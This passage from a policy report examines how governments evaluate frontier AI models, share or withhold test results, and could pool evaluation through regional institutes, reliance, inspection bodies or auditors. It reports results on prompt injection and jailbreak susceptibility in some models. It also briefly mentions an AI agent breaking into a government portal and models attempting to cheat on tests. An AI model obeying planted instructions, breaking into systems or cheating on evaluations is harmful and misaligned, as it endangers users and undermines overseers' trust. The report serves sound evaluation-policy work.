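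*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains enough detail to be useful to other governments. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model on cyber tasks, and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. This result is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably.

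None of this would help an attacker much. The report also contained no commercial secrets, since Moonshot had not given either institute confidential information. An institute can often publish results about a foreign company's model more easily than results about a domestic one, because it has no relationship with the developer to lose.

A second reason to keep a task set private is that developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, suggest how much this could matter. The model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, 5 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, it scored 44%, 16 points below Opus. The tests measure different skills, so training on public tasks may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench. But if CAISI published PortBench, developers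 could train on its tasks too, and the scores would become less reliable.

A new institute can download only public tests, which developers have already seen. Private tests are more valuable, but each additional copy makes them slightly harder to keep secret.

Some elicitation methods are harmless to share. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) prints a custom prompt for mathematics questions. The model's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A prompt or tool that improved a model's cyber attacks by the same amount would be useful to criminals. But much of the improvement in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments came from bigger token budgets and repeated attempts, which any serious attacker would think of. Institutes could publish general lessons like these and restrict the prompts, tools and training that work on a particular dangerous task.

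A stolen biology evaluation could do more harm than a stolen copy of The Last Ones, which represents a fictional network, so its theft would mainly spoil the test. A list of the biology questions that specialists consider most dangerous could guide someone who wanted to cause harm. CAISI has a private set of sensitive biology questions and publishes only how often models answered them and in how much detail. It found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. Another government can act on that finding, but it can't rerun the test, and the test doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

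### What rivals can work on together

Thurnherr's network consists mostly of friendly governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what countries such as the United States and China could safely do together, including both parallel work towards an agreed goal and joint projects.

Rivals have cooperated even on the safety of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together, and China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers in this field since 2017.

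Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety research also makes models more useful.
- It could help the rival more than the country that shares.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in power or communications networks.
- It could let a partner do harm directly, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

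They then compare research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation, and conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and it needn't reveal how to build a better model. The partners can also agree in advance what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals also have a reason to develop these methods jointly, because neither would trust a checking device that the other had designed alone.

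Verification still has risks. An inspector in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools so that it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws. Some mathematical methods for checking a system could also reveal abilities its developer didn't know about.

Protocols are written procedures, such as what a company should do when a model crosses a risk threshold or what counts as an AI incident. They mostly record what all sides already know, so writing them together reveals few secrets. The greater danger is political, because countries and companies often push for standards that suit them.

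Infrastructure is harder to share because a computing cluster meant for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluation methods are harder to share partly because elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, can also help developers improve their models. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to think step by step, which evaluators found useful and some developers later built into their products. A good measure of a dangerous ability could also help somebody trying to develop it. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in either area, and they consider high-level testing frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot fairly safe to share. Rivals could also study how to make tests reliable, or test whether models produce biased or false content, without revealing much.

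The comparison covers risks but not benefits, so it doesn't establish which area is most worth pursuing. Verification seems to offer less immediate help than evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues describe current methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification as severely underdeveloped. Methods for checking computing use are also at an early stage. A treaty might one day depend on these methods, but a government can't use them this year to find out whether a new model could attack its banks.

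### Why governments keep security monitoring national

Even close allies keep most security monitoring to themselves, partly because it depends on secrets about their weaknesses. To estimate what a model could do to Britain's power stations, someone has to know how those stations are protected. Britain would be reluctant to share that information with nine other governments, and several of them would have little use for it.

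Monitoring also depends on intelligence about adversaries. On 8 September 2026, the NSA and two American partners warned that Chinese AI companies were carrying out "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. An AI company can detect some of this in its own records, but tying the activity to particular organisations may take intelligence work. If the agencies explained exactly how they knew, the organisations responsible could learn how to avoid detection.

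Governments can share a conclusion without its evidence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement cited no secret sources or methods. A company can still act on the warning, but a government outside the partnership can't judge how strong the evidence is or whether it applies to its own systems.

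In May, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), told members of parliament that no EU or national authority in Europe had yet tested Claude Mythos, so her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts. Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, which draws on Politico, also reports her warning that Chinese companies such as Alibaba seemed close to building models with similar hacking abilities. Several Chinese suppliers had stopped updating models they used to release openly. If that continues, governments will depend much more on their intelligence services to learn what Chinese models can do.

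Chinese evaluators also withhold information. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT put one model in its "controllable" category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so a foreign government can't tell which models to worry about.

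### American tests of Chinese models

The United States publishes more about Chinese models than China's own evaluators do. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, publish the results, and look for security flaws and signs of foreign influence in the models.

| Model | Report | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
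| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to a model from December 2025, and in cyber to one from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3, with AISI | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, but well behind the best American models |

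CAISI uses a method from educational testing to put models on a single scale. The method assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts capability into a score on which every 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

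DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be expected to solve it about 7% of the time.

CAISI took some good precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, ran the model on servers it rented, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Running the model itself also meant it didn't have to send private test questions to a Chinese company.

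A government that trusted DeepSeek would have thought DeepSeek V4 Pro closer to the frontier than CAISI did. CAISI (2026) estimates that the model is 8 months behind, and concludes that DeepSeek's choice of tests made it look about as good as American models released two months earlier, a difference of 6 months. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the model 3 to 6 months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, so the developer's own estimate differs from CAISI's by 2 to 5 months.

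The safety results are harder to dismiss because they would matter to a ministry choosing software in any country. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

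A foreign government would also notice who did the testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying the report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but an Indian or Brazilian official might also want to know how often they repeat misleading American ones. The political framing doesn't make the test scores wrong. Other governments can check many of the scores, because the DeepSeek models are open-weight and several of the tests are public, but they can't check those from CAISI's private tests.

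Small differences between reports can be hard for outsiders to explain. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of a model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The joint report with AISI, published on 23 July, gave the same model 24% and didn't explain the difference. The difference is too small to change the conclusion, but another institute reproducing the work would need to know which set-up to copy.

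American officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, but these reports came out in July. Either the halt was short or it didn't cover Chinese models. If it didn't cover Chinese models, the world would learn a lot from CAISI about the models the United States considers a threat and much less about the more capable ones that American companies build.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

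In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They told the US government first. On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The three bodies didn't name the algorithms, but they urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

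Others received different amounts of information. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not give all the details. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that the US had briefed Britain. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate danger.

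In their own joint statement on 5 December, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when.

The NSA also tried to control the research itself. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit AI cryptography research to small, defined teams that coordinate with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which relays a Financial Times report. The companies seem to have continued at least some testing. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

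Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company published the attacks because they didn't affect any system in use. On 30 November, it also published four papers about a theoretical quantum attack, separate from the withheld findings. Anthropic evidently treats cryptographic research as shareable unless it threatens systems that people rely on.

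This is close to what Thurnherr recommends. A leak could harm national security, so the findings belong in the most restricted tier, which still allows sharing with a trusted ally. But the case also shows a gap in Thurnherr's framework, which moves test results into a less restricted tier once the model is on sale. These findings would be just as dangerous after the models' release, because the weaknesses are in everyone else's systems. They should stay secret until enough of those systems have changed, which could take years.

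### What secrecy costs everyone else

The best argument for withholding the details is that most organisations don't need them. The advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography is public, and it is the same for a European bank as for an American one. On 3 December a European Commission spokesman said Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Publishing the method would also give attackers a head start on systems that will take years to replace.

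But a government also has to decide how quickly to act and which systems to fix first, and the public advice is much less helpful for that. The NCSC told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to its existing timetable, with the most important work finished by 1 January 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The dates may differ because two technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole country can, but a government that hasn't seen the findings can't tell whether that is the reason or whether 2031 is too late.

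Delay is risky even if nobody can use the attack yet. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a ministry waits two years to protect its most sensitive messages, an adversary may already have copies of everything the ministry sent in the meantime.

Germany's experience shows how poor information can waste effort. On 3 December its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. The agency found the real risk and timetable hard to determine, according to Boursorama's *L'agence allemande chargée de la cybersécurité préconise une transition rapide*, a translated Reuters report. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. An ally briefed on the findings could presumably have told the BSI this without revealing anything about the method.

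Secrecy also prevents independent checks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post about the July research, explains that a complete and practical attack is easy to verify because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. Attacks that only save some computing time are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts must still confirm that the proof's opening statement describes the real problem. Outsiders can't run either kind of check when the companies withhold both the code and the proof.

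Britain's confirmation helps, because the NCSC has its own cryptographers and no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the public accounts don't show whether those cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves. Both governments have also said there is no immediate threat, the kind of reassurance outsiders most need to check. Constantin reports that AI companies told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. If they could, whether the reassurance holds depends on how much more they would need and how soon somebody else could get it.

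Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven in Belgium, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms and expected Europe to get the key information only after a delay. Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"* reports, citing Politico, that European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information.

The companies' argument also weakens the case for telling so few governments. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, they stressed that American firms are not the only ones developing these capabilities. If a Chinese laboratory could make the same discovery within months, secrecy will protect people for only a short time. The US government could use that time to tell more of its allies which algorithms are weak and roughly how much computing an attack would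 take, without revealing the method. Even this would carry some risk, because knowing where a weakness lies makes it easier to find.

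## Which arrangements could combine shared testing with national independence?

Most countries would probably do best to rely on a trusted foreign institute for the most expensive tests and keep a small national team that can check the institute's results. No arrangement gives a government both shared testing and full independence. Every arrangement also needs the cooperation of developers, and often of their home governments.

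### The case for governing evaluation internationally

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine areas of AI policy to find out where states have most to gain from acting together. They used four factors:

- Cross-border externalities, where a model built in one country harms people in another
- Regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to avoid strict rules
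- Uneven governance capacity, where some governments can make and check decisions about AI much better than others
- Interoperability, since incompatible national rules can split markets and weaken safety measures

They found strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and content provenance (tracing where content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

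The high score for evaluation makes sense. An agent from an American company broke into an Australian government portal, so Australia has an interest in how well American agents are tested. Developers can launch first in a country that doesn't require tests. Few governments can run the tests themselves, and a company that sells in ten countries could face ten slightly different versions of the same cyber test. The lower score for bias mitigation also makes sense, because what counts as unfair treatment depends on a country's laws and society. For example, a test for caste discrimination in hiring tools would be valuable in India but of little use in Norway.

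Dennis and colleagues caution that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that many AI issues don't need it. Their four factors are reasons for states to cooperate, so a high score doesn't show who should run the tests or whether states will agree to share them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared, discusses the same four factors and notes that coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experiments with different rules, can involve long negotiations, and makes it harder for countries to adapt rules to their own circumstances. The loss of experimentation may be the most serious drawback for evaluation, because nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. If every institute had adopted AISI's earlier budget of 2.5 million tokens as a fixed standard, they would have taken longer to learn how badly it understated the newest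 models' capabilities. Negotiation is also slow, and the international network published its first best-practice document 20 months after its founding.

### How much a second evaluator adds

Shared methods save work, but they also make it more likely that two institutes will make the same mistake. Suppose each of two institutes misses a hazard 30% of the time. If their tests are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they run identical tests, they miss it together 30% of the time, and the second institute adds nothing. If they use one shared method in half of cases and independent methods in the rest, both miss it 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5% of the time.

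A weaker team can therefore be worth having if it works differently. Suppose the first evaluator misses the hazard 30% of the time and the second misses it 60% of the time, but their errors are fully independent. Both then miss it 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time, slightly less often than two strong teams that share half their methods. A small institute that uses its own methods may add more than a larger one that copies AISI.

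Real tests are never fully independent, even when the teams have no contact, because some hazards are harder to find than others. If each team misses 10% of the easy hazards and 50% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each team misses 30% overall. But the share that both teams miss is (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

Extra evaluators also raise more false alarms. If two independent teams each wrongly report a danger 10% of the time, a government that acts on either report will act wrongly 19% of the time. Governments can reduce these errors by having the teams examine each other's evidence before anyone restricts a product.

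The example suggests that two institutes can use the same software to record results and lose little independence, although a bug could cause errors in both sets of results. They lose much more if they share the tasks, the elicitation method and the assumptions about what an attacker would try.

### Five arrangements compared

The developer holds a closed model under all five arrangements in the table, so the arrangements differ in who gets to test it. Anyone can hold and test an open-weight model.

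| Arrangement | Who supplies the skill | Who tests a closed model | Who can publish | What stays national | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full institute in every country | Each government | Every institute that can get access | Each institute, within its agreements with developers | Everything | Too few evaluators, and developers turn smaller institutes away |
| Regional or pooled institute | Several governments together | The joint institute | The joint institute, under rules its members agree | Intelligence, local tests and most decisions | Members disagree, or too few of them send good staff |
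| Reliance or mutual recognition | The trusted institute | The trusted institute | The trusted institute | Local tests and the final decision | The trusted institute makes a mistake or loses access |
| International inspection body | Staff whom member states lend or the body recruits | The body's inspectors | The body, within the limits of a treaty | Intelligence and most enforcement | The countries that build frontier models refuse to join |
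| Accredited private auditors | Companies and non-profits | The auditor | The auditor, usually with redactions | Accreditation, intelligence and enforcement | Auditors go easy on the companies that pay them |

### A full institute in every country

A country with its own institute can choose its tests, keep its secrets and reach its own conclusions. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies can't be left to assess their own work and that democratic institutions should assess it.

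There are too few evaluators for every country to staff an institute the size of AISI. If each of the network's ten founding members had 100 technical staff, roughly as many as AISI has, they would need 1,000 people, far more than the few hundred who now do this work outside AI companies. Money is the smaller problem, since ten budgets the size of AISI's would total about £660 million a year.

Developers might not cooperate with that many institutes either. Ten teams could test a model at the same time, but all of them would want to talk to the few engineers who know it best, in the weeks when those engineers are busiest.

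*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing mix of overlapping evaluations. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) adds that one country might class a system as low risk and another as high risk. Some disagreement of this kind would be justified, because a model that can attack a particular industrial controller is more dangerous to a country whose power stations use that controller.

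Governments are setting up institutes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with bodies that test foundation models. Most of these bodies will presumably stay much smaller than AISI, so they will need to specialise or work with others.

### Regional and pooled institutes

The EU AI Office is the closest thing to a regional evaluator because it can test models under one law for 27 countries. Small member states don't each have to build a cyber range, and developers have to take the office seriously because the EU market is so large. But its safety team is still small, so the EU has pooled its members' legal power much faster than their technical skill.

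Countries outside the EU could agree to pool staff in a joint institute. If ten governments each lent ten evaluators, it would have about as many technical staff as AISI. If the evaluators went home after two years, their governments would also gain experienced staff of their own.

Some governments have shown early interest in such arrangements. Around the time of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint call, led by Norway and Finland, for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, and describes the statement as "just a call to action". In a smaller, more practical step, South Korea and Singapore recently tested AI agents together for data leaks.

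A pooled institute could divide its work by subject, with one country building biology tests and another building cyber ranges. This would cover more risks, but only one team would look for each hazard, and in the example above a single team would miss 30% of them. The members could reasonably accept that for minor risks and pay for a second team on the most dangerous ones.

Members would not share intelligence about their own weaknesses, which would limit how well the joint institute could design tests around national threats. They might also disagree over what to publish, especially if a finding embarrassed a company from a member country. The institute would also still need access to closed models. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to Claude Mythos 5, even though the EU is a much larger market than Britain.

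### Relying on a trusted institute

Reliance means that a regulator uses another authority's assessment instead of its own or alongside it. Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree in advance to accept each other's assessments.

CEPA makes a fairly strong case for relying on AISI, which the US government and the EU both respect. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The author, Marta Granados Hernández, holds a Google public policy fellowship, and Google is one of the developers that AISI tests, but the main facts in favour of AISI are well documented elsewhere.

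CEPA also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI and doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Bradley described AISI's partnership with the US government as "very robust", but AISI still lost access in September 2026.

Any country that relied on AISI would also have lost its early warning, because of a dispute it had no part in. It might not have known this, since British ministers don't always disclose which models AISI can test, and it could have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

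A good reliance agreement would require AISI to tell its partners which models it had tested and which it had been unable to test. AISI would also share its run records, token budgets and scoring rules so that partners could look for mistakes. The agreement would set a date after which partners should stop trusting a result, because a developer may change a model within weeks of a test.

The partner would need people who could read those records. A team of perhaps ten evaluators could do this, and could also rerun a sample of tasks on open-weight models and build tests in local languages. Without such a team, a government could receive all the records and still have to take AISI's conclusions on trust.

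*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that countries that are good at arranging mutual recognition could gain disproportionate influence over AI governance, as a form of soft power. This gives Britain a good reason to offer its results to others, but a country that accepts them also accepts British judgements about which attackers matter and how much risk is too much. The accepting country can limit this by using the British measurements but setting its own thresholds.

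The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes as its model the mutual recognition systems of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. These systems help manufacturers avoid repeating product tests in every country. The comparison works best for routine checks with settled methods. It fails for frontier models because developers keep changing them and because, as the network's pilot exercise showed, scores depend heavily on who runs the test.

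Mutual recognition would also require countries to accept each other's findings. For example, Britain could accept Kenya's findings on whether a model assists with fraud in Kiswahili, while Kenya accepted Britain's on cyber attacks. This would serve Kenya better than translating and annotating tests that others run, though Kenya would first need the means to run models itself.

### An international inspection body

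Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent for a global AI authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop those weapons from spreading. The comparison is appealing because governments already treat the largest training runs as a security matter, and because dangerous models, like nuclear weapons, threaten people far beyond the country that makes them.

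The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for chips than for models. Uranium is scarce, and inspectors can measure it. Advanced AI chips are also physical, and few companies can make them, so an inspector might be able to count them and check roughly how a data centre had used them. But anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them, and inspectors can't measure what a model can do without a long and uncertain evaluation. An AI inspectorate could therefore confirm that a company had stayed within a limit on computing power and still miss a dangerous capability.

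This is a weakness of treaties that depend on computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold. Such a threshold would help in choosing which developers to inspect first, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are safe.

An inspection body would also have to hire from the same small group of evaluators as everyone else. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, no central body currently has the capacity or authority to coordinate even the existing efforts, and AI governance is likely to remain spread across many organisations, as it is in finance, climate and food safety.

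The body's greatest advantage would be that a treaty could cover models a company uses internally and never sells. A country can't regulate those models by setting conditions on its own market. But the United States and China would both have to let foreign inspectors into their leading companies, and each would suspect some of the inspectors of working for the other. This looks like the least achievable of the five arrangements in the next few years.

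The World Internet Conference's 2025 framework also refers to the international scale for rating the seriousness of nuclear events, a more modest precedent that might be useful sooner. A similar scale for AI incidents would need only common definitions and prompt reports, not access to models. It would help governments decide which incidents deserve an urgent response, but it would rate incidents only after they had happened.

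### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors could expand the supply of evaluators faster than governments can, because they can pay more. Brundage and colleagues want them to look beyond the model and check a company's claims about its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. These subjects are important because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, and a test like Zero Energy can't cover them.

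Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so a government that accepts a private audit today takes some risk that the company misled the auditor.

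Payment is the most obvious weakness, since a company can choose an auditor that is likely to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the American one that supervises the auditors of listed companies, to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The government would approve its standards. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or might benefit from a larger market for them, so they have an interest in the idea, but they also know better than most how such assessments go wrong.

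Financial auditing is a useful precedent for giving outsiders access to confidential information, because companies already show their accounts to auditors under strict terms. It is a weaker precedent for producing reliable results, because accountants work to settled standards, while AI evaluators still disagree about basic choices such as how to count a model's attempts to cheat. Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit's conclusions should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days for an AI model.

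Auditors could publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. How much this would help a foreign government depends largely on which regulator receives the full report. A ministry in Nairobi that could read only the summary would be little better off than it is now.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) that verifiers should work across borders. One auditor could then serve several governments, which would save money but repeat any blind spot in every country that used its reports. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring a different firm to do the next audit.

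Cavanaugh and Camilleri want British firms to evaluate models for critical infrastructure. They suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories and inspectors, could approve the firms that meet AISI's requirements. This would keep the expertise in the country, though private companies would supply it. The government would still need its own evaluators, because officials have to be able to recognise a weak test to recognise a weak auditor.

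### American rules on outside audits

The United States is already moving towards private auditing. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord they had signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Hiring auditors first could still be better than waiting, provided they can revise their plans once the standards appear.

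An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise. But an annual audit suits slow-moving subjects, such as security procedures and safety culture, better than models that companies replace every few months. Until the audits begin, the voluntary accord will also matter more than the law.

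Both schemes could help other countries indirectly, since an American audit that makes a company improve its safeguards protects that company's customers everywhere. They would help other governments make their own decisions only if those governments could see the findings. Allies could ask for the full reports under the same confidentiality terms as an American regulator, a much smaller request than access to the models.

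### Britain's offer to act as a broker

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain could act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He pointed to Britain's ties with the United States and the EU and to its work with China, India and Brazil.

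Burnham wants the G20 to agree in November 2027 on independent checks of developers. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he accepted the world could not wait until then to act. According to IBTimes UK, AISI is expected to propose international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Yet Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 27 November, said the government would give full details of its G20 priorities only after the Miami summit.

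AISI is the strongest part of the offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be a credible broker on technical subjects because of its staff and because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also considers Britain well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

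Britain's dependence on American models makes it a less neutral broker than it would like to be, because it would find it hard to propose a rule that Washington disliked while AISI was seeking access to the next American model. Britain didn't sign the Norwegian and Finnish statement. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought it should have, and said the government would want to stay in step with the United States partly because of AISI's special access to American models.

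The proposal also leaves open who the independent experts would be. If companies could choose them, the agreement might change little, but if governments chose them, a developer could face requests from every G20 member. AISI's standards could settle part of this by specifying the minimum access an evaluator needs and letting several governments jointly nominate one team.

British officials have reportedly told companies that they expect full visibility of new models, and have threatened legislation to secure it. A law would make Britain a more credible broker, because Britain could show other governments a working rule. But AISI could still lose access to a model if the American government ordered a company to withhold it.

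### Chinese-led plans for coordinated evaluation

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposed a global system centred on the UN in 2025. Its November 2026 report is more specific about testing. The report calls for countries to coordinate evaluations so that the results are "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", and to check over time whether companies and others have kept their safety commitments. It also calls for making testing tools, standard methods and public case studies available to more countries. The report does not represent any country's position.

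These aims are sensible, and meeting them would help a country without evaluators more than a statement of principles would. But reviewable results require openness, and China's own practice is not yet that open, since the think tank CAICT anonymised most of its test results. Naming the models would be an easy first step. A more demanding one would be to let a foreign institute test a closed Chinese model before its release.

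China also led the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders, who signed on 16 July, include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The organisation's stated aims are broad and include ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. It could become useful for training evaluators, especially if Chinese companies keep releasing open-weight models for them to practise on.

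A second group of evaluators with different methods could even improve safety, for the reason given in the duplication example, but only if the two groups read each other's results. If Chinese-led and Western institutes dismissed each other's warnings as propaganda, each country would benefit from only one of the two systems the world was paying for.

### Whether states have a reason to cooperate

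The United States has the best models and seems to have the least to gain from sharing tests of them, because it can test them itself. It also worries that restrictions could help China catch up. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, which makes the American objection serious for any global plan.

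Smaller countries have a different reason to hold back, because they can often use other people's results for free. Suppose a test costs £10 million to build and is worth £3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain £30 million, but no country gains enough to build it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay.

A pooled institute could solve the smaller countries' problem. If each of the ten paid £1 million, each would be £2 million better off. But a country could refuse to pay and wait for the published results, so members would need to reserve some benefits for contributors, such as earlier results, access to the private tasks and places for their staff. Members could still warn everyone about an urgent danger.

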